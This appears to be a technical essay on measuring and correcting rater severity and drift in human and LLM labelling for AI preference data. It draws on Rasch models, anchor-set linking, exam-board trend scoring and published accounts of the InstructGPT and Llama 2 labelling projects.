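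$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_I}{\sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_{IR}/n_R + \sigma^2_{IO}/n_O + \sigma^2_E/(n_R n_O)}$$

where $I$, $R$ and $O$ stand for items, raters and occasions and $E$ for the remainder. When different people score different responses, severity counts as error too. The index of dependability, $\Phi$, therefore adds $\sigma^2_R/n_R + \sigma^2_O/n_O + \sigma^2_{RO}/(n_R n_O)$ to the denominator. One rater on one occasion gives a $G$ of 0.60 and a $\Phi$ of 0.50. Three raters raise these to 0.79 and 0.71. For scores from successive panels, $\Phi$ is the relevant figure.

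*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to three LLM judges and 141 safety items. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and disagreement between judges over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while adding more prompts and eight repetitions would bring only another 5% at 120 times the cost. Messing suggests recalibrating or removing a judge whose average is far from the others, and reviewing individual cases when judges disagree about particular items. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), judge severity was the largest source of variance after the essays themselves.

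Generalizability theory estimates the size of a problem but doesn't correct individual scores. Unless some items are rated again later, a change in the raters looks the same as a change in the items.

### Panels with nothing in common

The Rasch equation shows why. Suppose panel 2 shares no items and no raters with panel 1. Add any constant $c$ to the quality of every response that panel 2 scored, and add the same $c$ to the severity of every rater in panel 2:

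$$(\theta_n + c) - \delta_i - (\rho_j + c) - \tau_k = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

When successive panels are not linked, better responses marked by stricter raters and worse responses marked by more lenient ones give the same predicted probabilities, and more labels of the same kind would not help separate the two explanations. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, from the manual for Linacre's Facets software, explains that the program then reports one of infinitely many solutions that fit equally well. In another example from the manual, Winsteps' *Subsets.txt*, a candidate called Betty has the highest score, but she may have been the ablest or may have had the most lenient judges.

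A developer who compares the panels' raw averages implicitly assumes that all raters are equally severe, as Winsteps' *Subset detection = Yes* points out. The developer could instead assume that the two sets of items are equally good on average, so that any gap must come from the raters. That would be reasonable if the developer had divided one pool of items between the panels at random, for instance by holding back a random part of panel 1's pool for panel 2. It is a poor assumption when panel 2 rates new responses from an improved model.

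Fairly little overlap is enough to connect a project's ratings. In one set of essay ratings in *Judging Plans and Facets*, a full design used 1,152 ratings, while a reduced one connected all the candidates, judges and criteria with 180, though less precisely. Eckes's 18 raters would have formed three unconnected groups if one of them had not also marked two essays from the workload of each of the other 17. A link like that depends heavily on one person's consistency. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* warns that connections can also fail in practice, for example when raters who are supposed to rotate keep the same partner. It advises starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive, while there is still time to change the assignments.

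*Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends that all raters score the same linking set when most work gets a single rating, as in many preference projects. In a labelling project, an anchor set serves as the linking set.

### Linking through anchors

Suppose each panel scores its own new items from one to five, and both panels score the same anchor set.

| Average score | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Change |
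|---|---|---|---|
| New items | 3.8 | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| Anchor items | 3.6 | 3.3 | −0.3 |

Both panels scored the same anchor responses, so the 0.3 drop in anchor scores measures how much more severe panel 2 is. Adding 0.3 to panel 2's scores raises its average for the new items to 3.6 and leaves 0.2 of the 0.5 gap, which is a real difference in quality. Without the anchors, the developer might have concluded that the model had become 0.5 points worse.

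If the change from panel 1 to panel 2 varies between anchors with a standard deviation of 0.8, 50 anchors give the estimate of 0.3 a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.52, so severity could explain a small part of the gap or all of it. With 400 anchors, the interval narrows to between 0.22 and 0.38. Errors also build up when each panel shares anchors only with the one before. Linking panel 6 to panel 1 then takes five steps, and with 50 new anchors at each step the standard error grows from 0.11 to about 0.25. It is therefore better for every panel to score the original anchors as well.

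The calculation assumes that a response's quality has not changed between the two panels' ratings. This may fail for an answer about current events, or for medical advice that has since been revised. It also assumes that both panels rated anchors as they rated other responses, which is doubtful if raters recognise anchors and take extra care with them.

The strongest assumption is that panel 2 is stricter by the same amount on the anchors as on the new items. Suppose it is stricter only about medical answers, which make up half of the anchors but a tenth of the new items. An average change of 0.3 on the anchors then means a change of 0.6 on medical answers, so the right average correction for the new items is 0.06. Subtracting a constant is also unreliable near the ends of the scale, because a response that scores 1 cannot score lower. Fitting the Rasch model to all the scores together handles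 these limits better than using averages.

Raters who stay on can also link two panels if their severity has not changed. *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time* (O'Neill, 1999) describes four such raters, two of whom have changed in severity relative to the other two. One pair may have become more lenient or the other stricter, and the new scores are consistent with both explanations. O'Neill recommends checking each rater's record and choosing those who have been stable in the past. This helps when a few raters change independently, but if all of them have become stricter together, their relative positions stay the same and the check cannot detect the change. Stored responses are safer links because they do not change with experience.

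### What adjustment changed in a summarisation project

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, tested the Rasch approach on data from Stiennon and colleagues' project. Besides collecting preferences, the project had asked 15 raters to score summaries of news articles from one to seven for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The data contained 6,312 ratings of summaries from 19 sources, including human writers, models trained on written examples and models trained on human preferences. Agreement between raters who scored the same summary was modest, with weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish gave each rater separate thresholds so that they could also identify raters who kept to the middle of the scale.

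T5 ranked first among the models by raw average, followed by a model trained on written examples. After adjustment, two models trained on human preferences ranked above both of them and above the human-written summaries. The paper attributes the change to the raters, because those who scored one of the preference-trained models were severe, and one of these raters also avoided the ends of the scale.

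This shows that correcting for severity can change which model a developer would choose. It is much less certain that the new ranking is right. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so each source should have had a similar mix of strict and lenient raters. A rater who looks severe towards one source may have thought its summaries were worse. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who call their results a proof of concept, could not estimate a version with the source as a facet, so they fitted the model to each source separately. Each fit therefore has its own zero point, and a ranking across the fits is valid only if the raters' average severity was the same for every source.

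The case for adjusting for severity is clearer when raters saw different work. In *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of chatbots as emotional companions, one chatbot ranked first on a simple average that left out some judges, but third after the researchers adjusted for each judge's severity.

### Pairwise labels

Preference labels avoid part of this problem. If a strict rater takes the same amount off both responses, the severity cancels:

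$$(\theta_A - \rho_j) - (\theta_B - \rho_j) = \theta_A - \theta_B$$

A strict rater and a lenient one will then choose a given response equally often. Labels that record strength of preference are more affected by differences between raters, who may require different gaps in quality before calling a response "much better". The required gap works like a threshold in the Rasch model.

A change in how raters weigh the criteria does not cancel. Let $x_{Ac}$ and $x_{Bc}$ be the merits of the two responses on criterion $c$, and $w_c$ the weight that a panel gives to it. The log-odds of preferring A is the weighted sum of the differences:

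$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_c w_c\,(x_{Ac} - x_{Bc})$$

In the lisinopril pair, let A be the direct answer and B the cautious one, with A ahead by 1 in helpfulness and behind by 1 in caution. Panel 1 has weights of 1.2 for helpfulness and 0.6 for caution, so the log-odds of preferring A are 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 and A wins 65% of the time. Panel 2 has weights of 0.8 and 1.2, so the log-odds are −0.4 and A wins 40% of the time. Both panels see the same differences in helpfulness and caution, and neither is more severe in the Rasch model's sense.

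No single correction repairs this, because the effect depends on the pair:

| A's lead in helpfulness | A's lead in caution | Panel 1 prefers A | Panel 2 prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 65% | 40% |
| −1 | +1 | 35% | 60% |
| +1 | 0 | 77% | 69% |
| 0 | +1 | 65% | 77% |

In a batch with equal numbers of the first two kinds of pair, both panels would prefer A half the time, so the overall rate would not show the change. The choice of anchor pairs can also obscure what changed. If helpfulness and caution conflict in every anchor pair, as in the first row, the developer learns only the difference between the two weights, which fell from 0.6 to −0.4. That drop could mean that helpfulness lost weight or that caution gained it. Adding pairs that differ only in helpfulness would show which happened.

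Scores computed from pairwise choices need linking too. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had an LLM compare documents found by a search engine, separately for each query. Such comparisons fix each document's score only relative to the others for that query. The spread of scores can also vary between queries, because a judge may be more decisive about one set of documents than another. To link the sets, the judge also answered the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, such as whether it directly answers the query. These answers determined how far to shift and stretch each query's scores. The stretch varied about threefold between queries, and linking raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80.

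The same method might link successive panels if both answered a fixed set of questions about each response. Schmidt and colleagues could rely on one judge to answer the questions the same way for every query, but two panels may read them differently. The link would then be affected by the change it was supposed to measure.

### One scale of quality

The Rasch model gives each response a single quality, $\theta$. Criteria can vary in difficulty, but they must all measure that quality. Panels that weigh helpfulness and caution differently do not share a single ranking of responses, which is the main objection to correcting preference data with a severity model.

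The objection is more serious for some tasks than for others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked their four criteria and found that one scale described them fairly well. This result is only partly reassuring, because one of the four was overall quality, which the instructions defined as covering the other three. A good summary of a news story can also be accurate, complete and coherent at once, whereas the direct and cautious answers about lisinopril each lack something the other has.

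In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) looked for a common scale between people and LLMs. Nine LLMs rated up to 5,990 social media comments using a ten-question hate speech survey that its designers had calibrated on human ratings. The questions ranged from the comment's sentiment to whether it dehumanised people or called for genocide. They built a scale from the LLM ratings alone and linked it to the human scale through only the sentiment question. The milder questions then had similar spacing on the two scales, but those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further out on the LLM scale. Shifting the scale by a constant cannot align both groups, so linking through the genocide question would have made the milder questions appear misaligned instead.

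Even so, the two scales ranked the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. One scale may therefore be adequate for ranking items but not for carrying over a cut-off, such as the score at which a developer removes a comment. Ordinary agreement statistics were of little use in detecting the problem. On the violence question, the LLMs agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76), yet their thresholds were out of order, so the answer options did not form a proper scale. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to apply a stricter standard for calling a comment hateful.

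Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to human raters and 17 LLM judges, all scoring the same 1,600 summaries. They measured how far the scores on each criterion deviated from the models' predictions. When they kept only the expert raters and the larger LLMs, the two groups' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the correlation between their deviations was only 0.09. With all raters included, 75% of the LLMs' ratings for factual consistency counted as hard to predict, against 51% of the human ratings, while for coherence the figures were 35% and 57%. Noise must explain some of the weak correlation, since each figure averages only a few raters' errors, but noise alone would not explain why humans were more predictable on factual consistency and LLMs on coherence.

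Defenders of the Rasch approach, including Sachdeva and Boudol, treat a poor fit as information about the raters or the criteria, and would rather investigate it than add terms until the model fits. For a developer with rotating panels, this suggests scoring helpfulness, accuracy and caution separately on the anchor set and linking the panels on each. If the corrections are about the same size on all three, one severity adjustment is enough. If panel 2 is stricter only on caution, the developer has to decide how much caution should count, because statistical linking can't determine that.

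## Long-run records of human scoring in exams and classrooms

Examination boards try to hold raters to the standard during scoring, as well as adjusting scores afterwards. They have hired new raters each season for decades, and the scores they kept show how well these efforts work.

### The calibration routine

*Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022) describes how the American testing organisation ETS manages the people who score essays and spoken answers. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) gives figures for a similar routine at Palermo's employer, the scoring company Measurement Incorporated. The figures come from an English test that about 1.7 million students in 11 US states and territories took in 2017.

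Experts first choose responses that cover every score and the different ways of earning it, add some unusual ones, and agree on a score for each. New raters study the rubric and these scored examples, then score practice sets and receive feedback.

Raters next take a qualifying test. Palermo's raters had to match the experts' scores on at least 70% of the responses in at least one of two sets of ten, and a score two points off failed the set. Because the sets are so small, a rater who matches the experts only 60% of the time has a 62% chance of passing, ignoring the two-point rule. Raters who did better on the test were slightly more accurate afterwards, but experience and education made no detectable difference.

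Once scoring begins, the software mixes pre-scored responses in with the new ones, and raters can't tell them apart. Pre-scored responses made up 5% of the total in Palermo's data. One ETS programme with an experienced panel used the same rate, and another, which scored only occasionally, used 10%. Team leaders also reread a few of the responses each rater has scored, concentrating on raters who did badly on the pre-scored ones, and then give feedback. Raters who stay below the threshold are retrained or leave the panel, and the board may discard their scores and have the responses rescored.

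A single day's results are a poor basis for such decisions. If 5% of responses are hidden checks, a rater who scores 200 responses a day sees ten of them, and someone who is right 85% of the time will get seven or fewer right on 18% of days. Accumulating results over weeks, as ETS recommends, is therefore sensible before removing anyone.

The same records can help identify hidden responses whose consensus score may be wrong. One ETS programme flagged any hidden response on which fewer than 60% of scores matched the consensus, and an expert then checked the consensus score. The programme also tracked the whole panel's agreement with the experts by comparing each month's weighted kappa with the previous two years. Kappa had ranged from 0.78 to 0.85, and staff investigated any month outside that range or any steady trend within it.

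### Trend scoring

Boards use hidden responses to compare raters with experts, and trend scoring to compare one panel with an earlier one. In trend scoring, the later panel rescores a sample of the earlier panel's papers. In an ETS example, staff drew 2,000 responses from the previous three years, with at least 25 at each score from one to five, and mixed them with current work so that raters did not know which were old. Staff then grouped the old responses by original score and looked for drift whenever a group's average new score differed from its original score by more than 0.25.

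The sample can be proportional, with each score as common as it was originally, or balanced, with equal numbers of each. Balanced samples contain enough of the rare scores to show where raters are going wrong. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme, mixes the two designs for this reason. But any sample that isn't proportional can make raters appear to have drifted when they haven't.

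Suppose papers can score only 1 or 2, and the first panel gave 80% of them a 2 and 20% a 1. Raters make mistakes, so a second rater from the same panel would lower 10% of the 2s and raise 40% of the 1s. A later panel with exactly the same habits then rescores 100 papers.

| Sample | Raised from 1 to 2 | Lowered from 2 to 1 | Change in average | Same score twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (20 ones, 80 twos) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 84% |
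| Balanced (50 ones, 50 twos) | 20 | 5 | +0.15 | 75% |

With the balanced sample, the later panel looks more lenient and less reliable, although nothing has changed. A paired t-test, the usual check on whether an average has moved, gives a statistic of about 3.1, well above the significance threshold of about 2. This happens because a larger share of the 1s were doubtful to begin with, and the balanced sample contains too many 1s.

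Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, showed by direct calculation that both the rate of exact agreement and the t-statistic can mislead in this way. Weighting each score by its original frequency corrects the averages. In the example, 80% of −0.1 and 20% of +0.4 sum to zero. Weighting does not guarantee that the significance test is valid, because the test still treats the mix of original scores as random, although the board fixed it in advance.

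The error can go in either direction. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which the new score on a student's paper is unrelated to the old one. Depending on the sample, the same scoring behaviour looks like greater severity, greater leniency or no change.

Their remedy is to ask how often a second rater in the *first* year changed each score. Boards that double-score some papers already have this information. For each original score $k$, let $\bar{x}_k$ be the average second score from the first year, $\bar{y}_k$ the average score from the later panel, $s_k$ the standard error of the difference, and $w_k$ how common the score originally was. The overall test is

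$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k(\bar{x}_k - \bar{y}_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2}}$$

In the example, 40% of the 1s rise in both years and 10% of the 2s fall in both, so $E$ is zero no matter how many 1s and 2s the board samples.

Donoghue and Sgammato ran 1,000 simulations for each of 78,750 combinations of sample size, scale and drift. When there was no drift, the paired t-test gave far too many false alarms with balanced samples and often with mixed ones. The new test gave false alarms about 2% of the time under every design. The new test also detected real changes in 79% of cases on average, though it often missed modest shifts with only 50 papers.

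The same reasoning casts doubt on the 0.25 limit. If a paper first received the top score of 5, a second rater can only give it the same score or a lower one. If second raters in the original year gave 5 to 65% of such papers and 4 to the rest, their average was 4.65. A later panel with the same average would trigger an alarm even though scoring had not drifted.

### Raters who moved towards each other

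Hidden responses and trend scoring detect drift, but a board also needs to know whether feedback reduces it. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) examined this using an essay from the Golden State Examination, a Californian school exam. They estimated each rater's severity in five periods, using a model related to the Rasch model. During scoring, they gave information on drift to the table leaders, who interpreted it and reported to their raters.

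The raters drifted towards the mean, so strict and lenient raters became more alike. Feedback may have caused this, but the study can't show that it did because a planned comparison with a control condition failed. Hoskens and Wilson blamed contamination among the table leaders. Presumably, leaders who had seen the feedback let it influence how they dealt with raters who weren't meant to receive any. A developer repeating the experiment should assign whole teams, each with its own leader, to one condition or the other.

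Moving towards the mean is also different from moving towards the standard. If most of a panel is too lenient and one strict rater is right, feedback about the panel's average will make that rater less accurate. Agreement would still rise, and only pre-scored responses would reveal the mistake.

### Two years of classroom observation

Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, found that raters had still not settled on a common level of severity after nearly two years. They analysed ratings of 458 middle-school teachers, collected over two years using a standard protocol for observing lessons. Because teaching may itself improve or decline over that time, they had to estimate trends in the teaching and in the raters together. Raters' severity changed most in their first days of scoring and kept changing after that.

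The early drift matters most where turnover is high. If raters need a week to settle, about 4% of labels come from people in their first week when raters stay for six months, but nearly a quarter do when they stay for a month. A longer practice period would help, as would relabelling a sample of each newcomer's first few days of work. Neither would reduce the differences between experienced raters, and Casabianca and colleagues cite earlier findings that severity changes even when calibration continues throughout scoring.

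### Three years of a large testing programme

The record of a multi-state school test looks much more reassuring. *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019) measured raters' severity in three consecutive administrations from 2016 to 2018 by comparing their scores on hidden responses with the experts' scores. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable. Raters became slightly stricter on short English answers and some essay traits, but moderately more lenient on other essay traits.

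Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) estimated that the cumulative effect of this on students' results was less than one scaled score point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. All three researchers worked for the company, which had an interest in a good result. Comparing the effect with the full scale also makes it look smaller, since most students' scores lie in a much narrower band.

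The two records measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Casabianca and colleagues measured the severity of the raters themselves. The one-point figure is the effect of severity on a total score, which also depended on questions no human scored and in which stricter scoring in one place offset more lenient scoring in another. Each preference label goes into training directly, with no total to dilute a change in severity, so the moderate change on essays is more relevant to a developer than the one-point figure.

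The raters also had different tasks. Palermo's 2017 data come from the same company, and raters were more accurate on research questions, which each had their own rubric, than on writing tasks, which used a rubric shared across many questions. Palermo suggests that the specific rubrics gave clearer guidance, or that writing quality is more subjective. Judging a lesson is probably at least as open to interpretation as judging writing.

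The size of the panel may also explain part of the difference. Palermo analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to hidden responses. Individual accuracy varied considerably from day to day, but the average did not change over the weeks of scoring, because individual ups and downs largely cancel out in a group that large. However, Palermo's measure records only how far a score is from the expert's, not in which direction, so a panel that went from slightly lenient to equally severe would appear unchanged.

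### When the panel itself changes

*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national examination in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. A rater's severity in one year only weakly predicted their severity in the next. The group became more stable when its members stayed and less stable in years with many departures and newcomers.

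*Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time* (Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou, 2024) covers 45 rating sessions of a speaking examination in Finland between 2009 and 2019, with 104 raters and 59,899 candidates. As a group, the raters became somewhat more lenient. Both the lead examiner and a move between on-site and remote work could influence how they rated. A new lead examiner may interpret the same rubric differently, which is a form of guideline drift.

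Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024) used the same data in *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal* and found that raters who skipped sessions were more likely to become inconsistent. They attribute this to losing touch with the other raters, though people who skip sessions may differ in other ways. The result still suggests recalibrating freelancers who return after a break, as well as new ones.

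### From exam papers to preference labels

Most of the calibration routine transfers easily. At Palermo's rates, a project collecting a million labels would include about 50,000 hidden items. The company also had two raters score 15% of responses, which here would mean about 150,000 second labels. These are worth collecting even if nobody needs them at the time, because anyone who later studies trends will need to know how often raters on the first panel disagreed with each other.

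Trend scoring also works for pairs. Raters in the summarisation project agreed on 72% of comparisons, so even a panel with an unchanged standard would reverse about 28% of the old labels. The developer can see the direction of any change by separating the pairs that the direct answer won from those that the cautious answer won. If second raters in the first panel overturned 28% of the direct wins and the new panel overturns 45%, the standard has probably moved towards caution. Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same issues arise when a board compares two versions of an automated scoring system, so the method applies to LLM judges too.

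Exam tasks and rubrics stay much the same from year to year, and when boards reuse a question, students' answers remain broadly similar. In a preference project, each new model changes the answers, and a revised guideline can make the stored labels wrong. ETS tells boards to retire outdated examples, and a developer would have to do so far more often. Boards that don't reuse a question can check for drift against multiple-choice results. Preference projects rarely have an equivalent check for the choice between a direct and a cautious answer.

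The exam routine also depends on experts agreeing about each hidden response. If it were used for preference labels, it would favour easy pairs and tend to drop those on which careful raters split 60 to 40. But a change in how much weight raters give to caution would show up first in those contested pairs. Developers should keep some of them outside the qualifying test, record how raters split instead of a single correct answer, and compare that split with the next panel's. Reliably detecting a shift from 60–40 to 40–60 takes about a hundred labels from each panel, which can be spread over many similar pairs.

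## Records of preference-labelling projects

AI developers have published far less than examination boards have about how consistent their raters are. The most detailed accounts date from 2019 to 2023, when companies still described their labelling in research papers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) searched public documents about GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen for answers to ten questions. Most of the documents explained what raters did with each pair but contained little on how companies chose and trained the raters, and recent documents disclosed less than older ones. None of the questions covered how the panel of raters changed over time.

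### The first check for drift

Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project followed an earlier one, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which researchers and raters often disagreed. The researchers sent the labelling company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons, but then agreed with its raters on only 46% of summarisation items and 38% of sentiment items. Raters were choosing the best of four texts, so chance agreement would be 25%. The researchers also warned against evaluating a model with the same raters who had trained it, because the model may have learned to exploit their quirks.

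Stiennon and colleagues kept much closer contact with their raters. New raters were paid to practise on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. To stay, they had to meet minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers. After that, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare raters, show them their disagreements and dismiss the weakest.

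The researchers check for "labeler drift" by repeatedly having raters compare baseline summaries with human-written ones. The summaries only need to come from the same two sources each time, whereas trend scoring in exams reuses old papers. If neither source changes, the pairs should be about equally difficult in every batch, so a lasting change in how often the baseline wins suggests that the raters have changed. The researchers don't need stored verdicts, and if they use new posts, raters can't recognise old items.

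The win rate stayed "relatively constant, within noise", but the paper gives no figures, so the size of change that could have gone unnoticed depends on the number of comparisons. The researchers replaced the baseline several times. One version was compared with human summaries 12,779 times. Spread evenly over ten batches, that would be about 1,280 comparisons per batch, enough to detect a change of roughly four percentage points between two batches. The final version had only 1,335 comparisons in total, so a change between the first and second halves would have had to exceed about five points to be detected. Each new baseline also restarts the series, because a better model should win more often against the same human summaries. The developer can link the old and new series by including both versions in one batch.

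Such comparisons were also among the easiest in the project. Researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of them, compared with 65% for two summaries from the same reinforcement-trained model. A change in how raters settle close calls might therefore hardly affect the check. Repeating the harder comparison would not help, because two random samples from one model each win half the time regardless of the raters' standard. A developer worried about changes in how raters judge caution would do better to repeat a comparison between sources with opposite strengths, such as one fixed model prompted to answer directly and another to answer cautiously.

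### Held-out raters and a change of priorities

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its next large labelling project, which produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates had to agree with the researchers on roughly 75% of both comparisons and decisions about sensitive text, although these cut-offs were flexible. The researchers then hired a second group, the held-out raters, from the same suppliers. This group took no screening test and gave no training labels.

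*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5 points) and the held-out raters 77.3% (± 1.3). The two groups may have judged items of different difficulty, and agreement within each group doesn't show whether the groups agree with each other. These figures are therefore not enough to conclude that screening is useless.

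Another experiment in the paper comes closer to answering that. The researchers divided the training raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels from four, and tested it on the fifth. It predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters it had learned from. This drop of about three points is reassuring about rotation within one panel, but all five groups had passed the same screening and could ask the researchers questions in the same chat room. Training on early labels and testing on later ones would be closer to replacing one panel with another, provided the items were comparable.

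Large differences between models remained clear when the raters changed. The held-out raters also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. A developer can tolerate a good deal of inconsistency when choosing the better of two very different models, but not when training on thousands of close calls.

The guideline changed more than the raters appear to have. During the project, the researchers amended confusing instructions and dropped a question about whether a response was "potentially harmful", because raters had to guess how someone would use the response. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the text denigrates a protected class. They also had raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

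For the lisinopril pair, the training instructions favour the direct answer if it is more helpful, while the evaluation instructions favour the cautious one if the rater sees a risk in the direct answer. The same rater could follow both faithfully and give opposite labels. The researchers reversed the priorities deliberately. They explained that they really cared about the evaluation priorities, but building these into training would require difficult design decisions that they left for later. Anyone who pooled the two sets of labels without recording the guideline version could mistake the difference for rater drift.

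Asking raters for their impressions would not have revealed the inconsistency. All 19 who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly, yet the training raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

### Fourteen batches of Llama 2

Meta's project for Llama 2 was far larger, and its batch sizes, raters and prompts all changed over the same period. The first weekly batch had 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth had 249,356. Meta added raters throughout, and those who stayed became faster. It asked raters to begin with simple prompts and move to more complex ones. The average length of an example, including the conversation so far, rose from 547 to 1,008 tokens (words or parts of words).

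The share of near-ties (pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure") rose sharply over the same weeks. *Llama 2* attributes this rise to the improving models, which is plausible, but a panel that had become more reluctant to state a preference would also have produced it.

A simple model shows why. Let $s$ be the typical gap in quality between two responses (the standard deviation of the difference), and let $\tau$ be the smallest gap that a rater will report as a real preference. If the gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero, then

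$$\text{share of near-ties} = 2\,\Phi(\tau/s) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the ratio of $\tau$ to $s$ matters. Halving the gap between responses has exactly the same effect as doubling the raters' threshold, and no number of further labels on new pairs can separate the two.

Meta could have separated them by giving a random sample of pairs from the first batch to the raters working on the last one. The figures below are invented, and $\tau/s$ starts at 0.25 and ends at 0.5.

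| Share of near-ties | Only the models changed | Only the raters changed | Both changed equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| First raters, first pairs | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Last raters, last pairs | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Last raters, first pairs | 20% | 38% | 28% |

The explanations differ only in the bottom row. Relabelling about 200 old pairs would usually be enough to distinguish 28% from 20%. Meta already had suitable pairs because it set aside 1,000 examples from each batch to test its reward models, and relabelling 200 of them would have added less than 0.1% to the final week's work.

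Meta's raters wrote their own prompts before choosing between the replies, so a later rater relabelling these pairs would be judging answers to somebody else's question and might be unsure more often for that reason alone. A second rater should therefore label some of the first batch's pairs when the batch is first labelled, to provide a fair baseline for the later panel. Giving the same new pairs to long-serving raters and newcomers would also show whether any change in the threshold came from recruitment, though it would miss a change that both groups shared.

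Meta trained its reward model to put a wider gap between the scores of two responses when the rater had called one "significantly better", and required no extra gap for near-ties. If raters become more reluctant to express strong preferences, a reward model trained this way learns smaller differences, even when the raters still pick the same winners. Smaller differences are correct if the responses have become more alike.

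Harder pairs can also make raters look less reliable. *Llama 2* reports that raters agree less often when responses are similar. On Meta's own test data, its helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of choices marked "significantly better" but only 55% of near-ties. If near-ties became more common, overall rater agreement and model accuracy would both fall, even if nobody's standard had changed. Comparing agreement separately for each strength of preference helps but doesn't remove the problem, because the raters decide which pairs count as close.

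### Experts and outside raters

How readily raters call a tie can also differ between groups working at the same time. For *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), Yan, Lou and colleagues had two groups compare the same 209 pairs of responses. One group was highly educated staff with several rounds of training, and the other was external raters hired from the general public. Each group could prefer either response or call them equal. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. In the other 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other preferred one response.

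Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether a difference was large enough to count. When Yan and colleagues set ties aside, the two groups were consistent on 77% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 6.5%, with the remainder evidently including some ties. Among pairs where both groups named a winner, they agreed about 92% of the time. Replacing the experts with the external raters would change which pairs enter the training data much more often than it would reverse a preference. Yan and colleagues don't report an agreement rate within either group, so it's unclear how much of the 30% disagreement came from differences between the groups and how much from ordinary inconsistency.

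Yan and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a judge. It agreed with the experts 64% of the time, which they describe as a drop from the external raters' 70%. The comparison is biased against GPT-4 because its 85 items came mainly from cases where the two human groups had disagreed. On those items, GPT-4 agreed with the external raters only 44% of the time, so its verdicts were closer to the experts'.

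### Disclosures since 2025

Recent projects give more detail on how raters qualify than on how panels change. *PLLuM* (2025), an account of a family of Polish language models, reports that labelling began in September 2024 with members of the research consortium and contractors from an outside company. All of them went through a calibration phase, and only those who agreed often enough with expert labels could continue. Such a test can only show that raters began near the same standard. The labelling platforms also kept logs and versions, which a developer needs to trace a later change to a particular rater or instruction.

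Raters can still differ widely after a round of calibration. At Salesforce, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, hired three raters to score 209 recorded conversations from one to five. The raters had written descriptions of scores 1, 3 and 5 and attended a calibration meeting before the main batch. Their average scores for speech clarity still ranged from 3.74 to 4.85. If someone as lenient as the most lenient rater replaced the strictest, the panel's average would rise by 0.37 points with no improvement in the product. The raters scored each recording separately, so part of the difference would cancel out if they chose between two recordings instead.

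Some developers now collect scores and preferences together. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first score each response on matters such as factual grounding, safety and format, and then compare the responses side by side. The scores could help explain a change in preferences between panels. If two panels give the same scores for safety but choose different winners, they probably weigh safety differently. The raters also see an analysis of the user's intent, written by the model being trained. A new version may interpret queries differently, which could change the raters' verdicts even if the guideline stays the same.

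*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a check much like an anchor set. The researchers took pairs with human-verified labels and relabelled them by several methods. LLMs matched the original labels more often with human guidance than alone. Adding retrieved examples raised the match rate further, above that of fresh human labelling. A developer changing methods could use the same test to see how far the new labels depart from the old ones, although labels that match closely would also repeat any mistakes in the originals.

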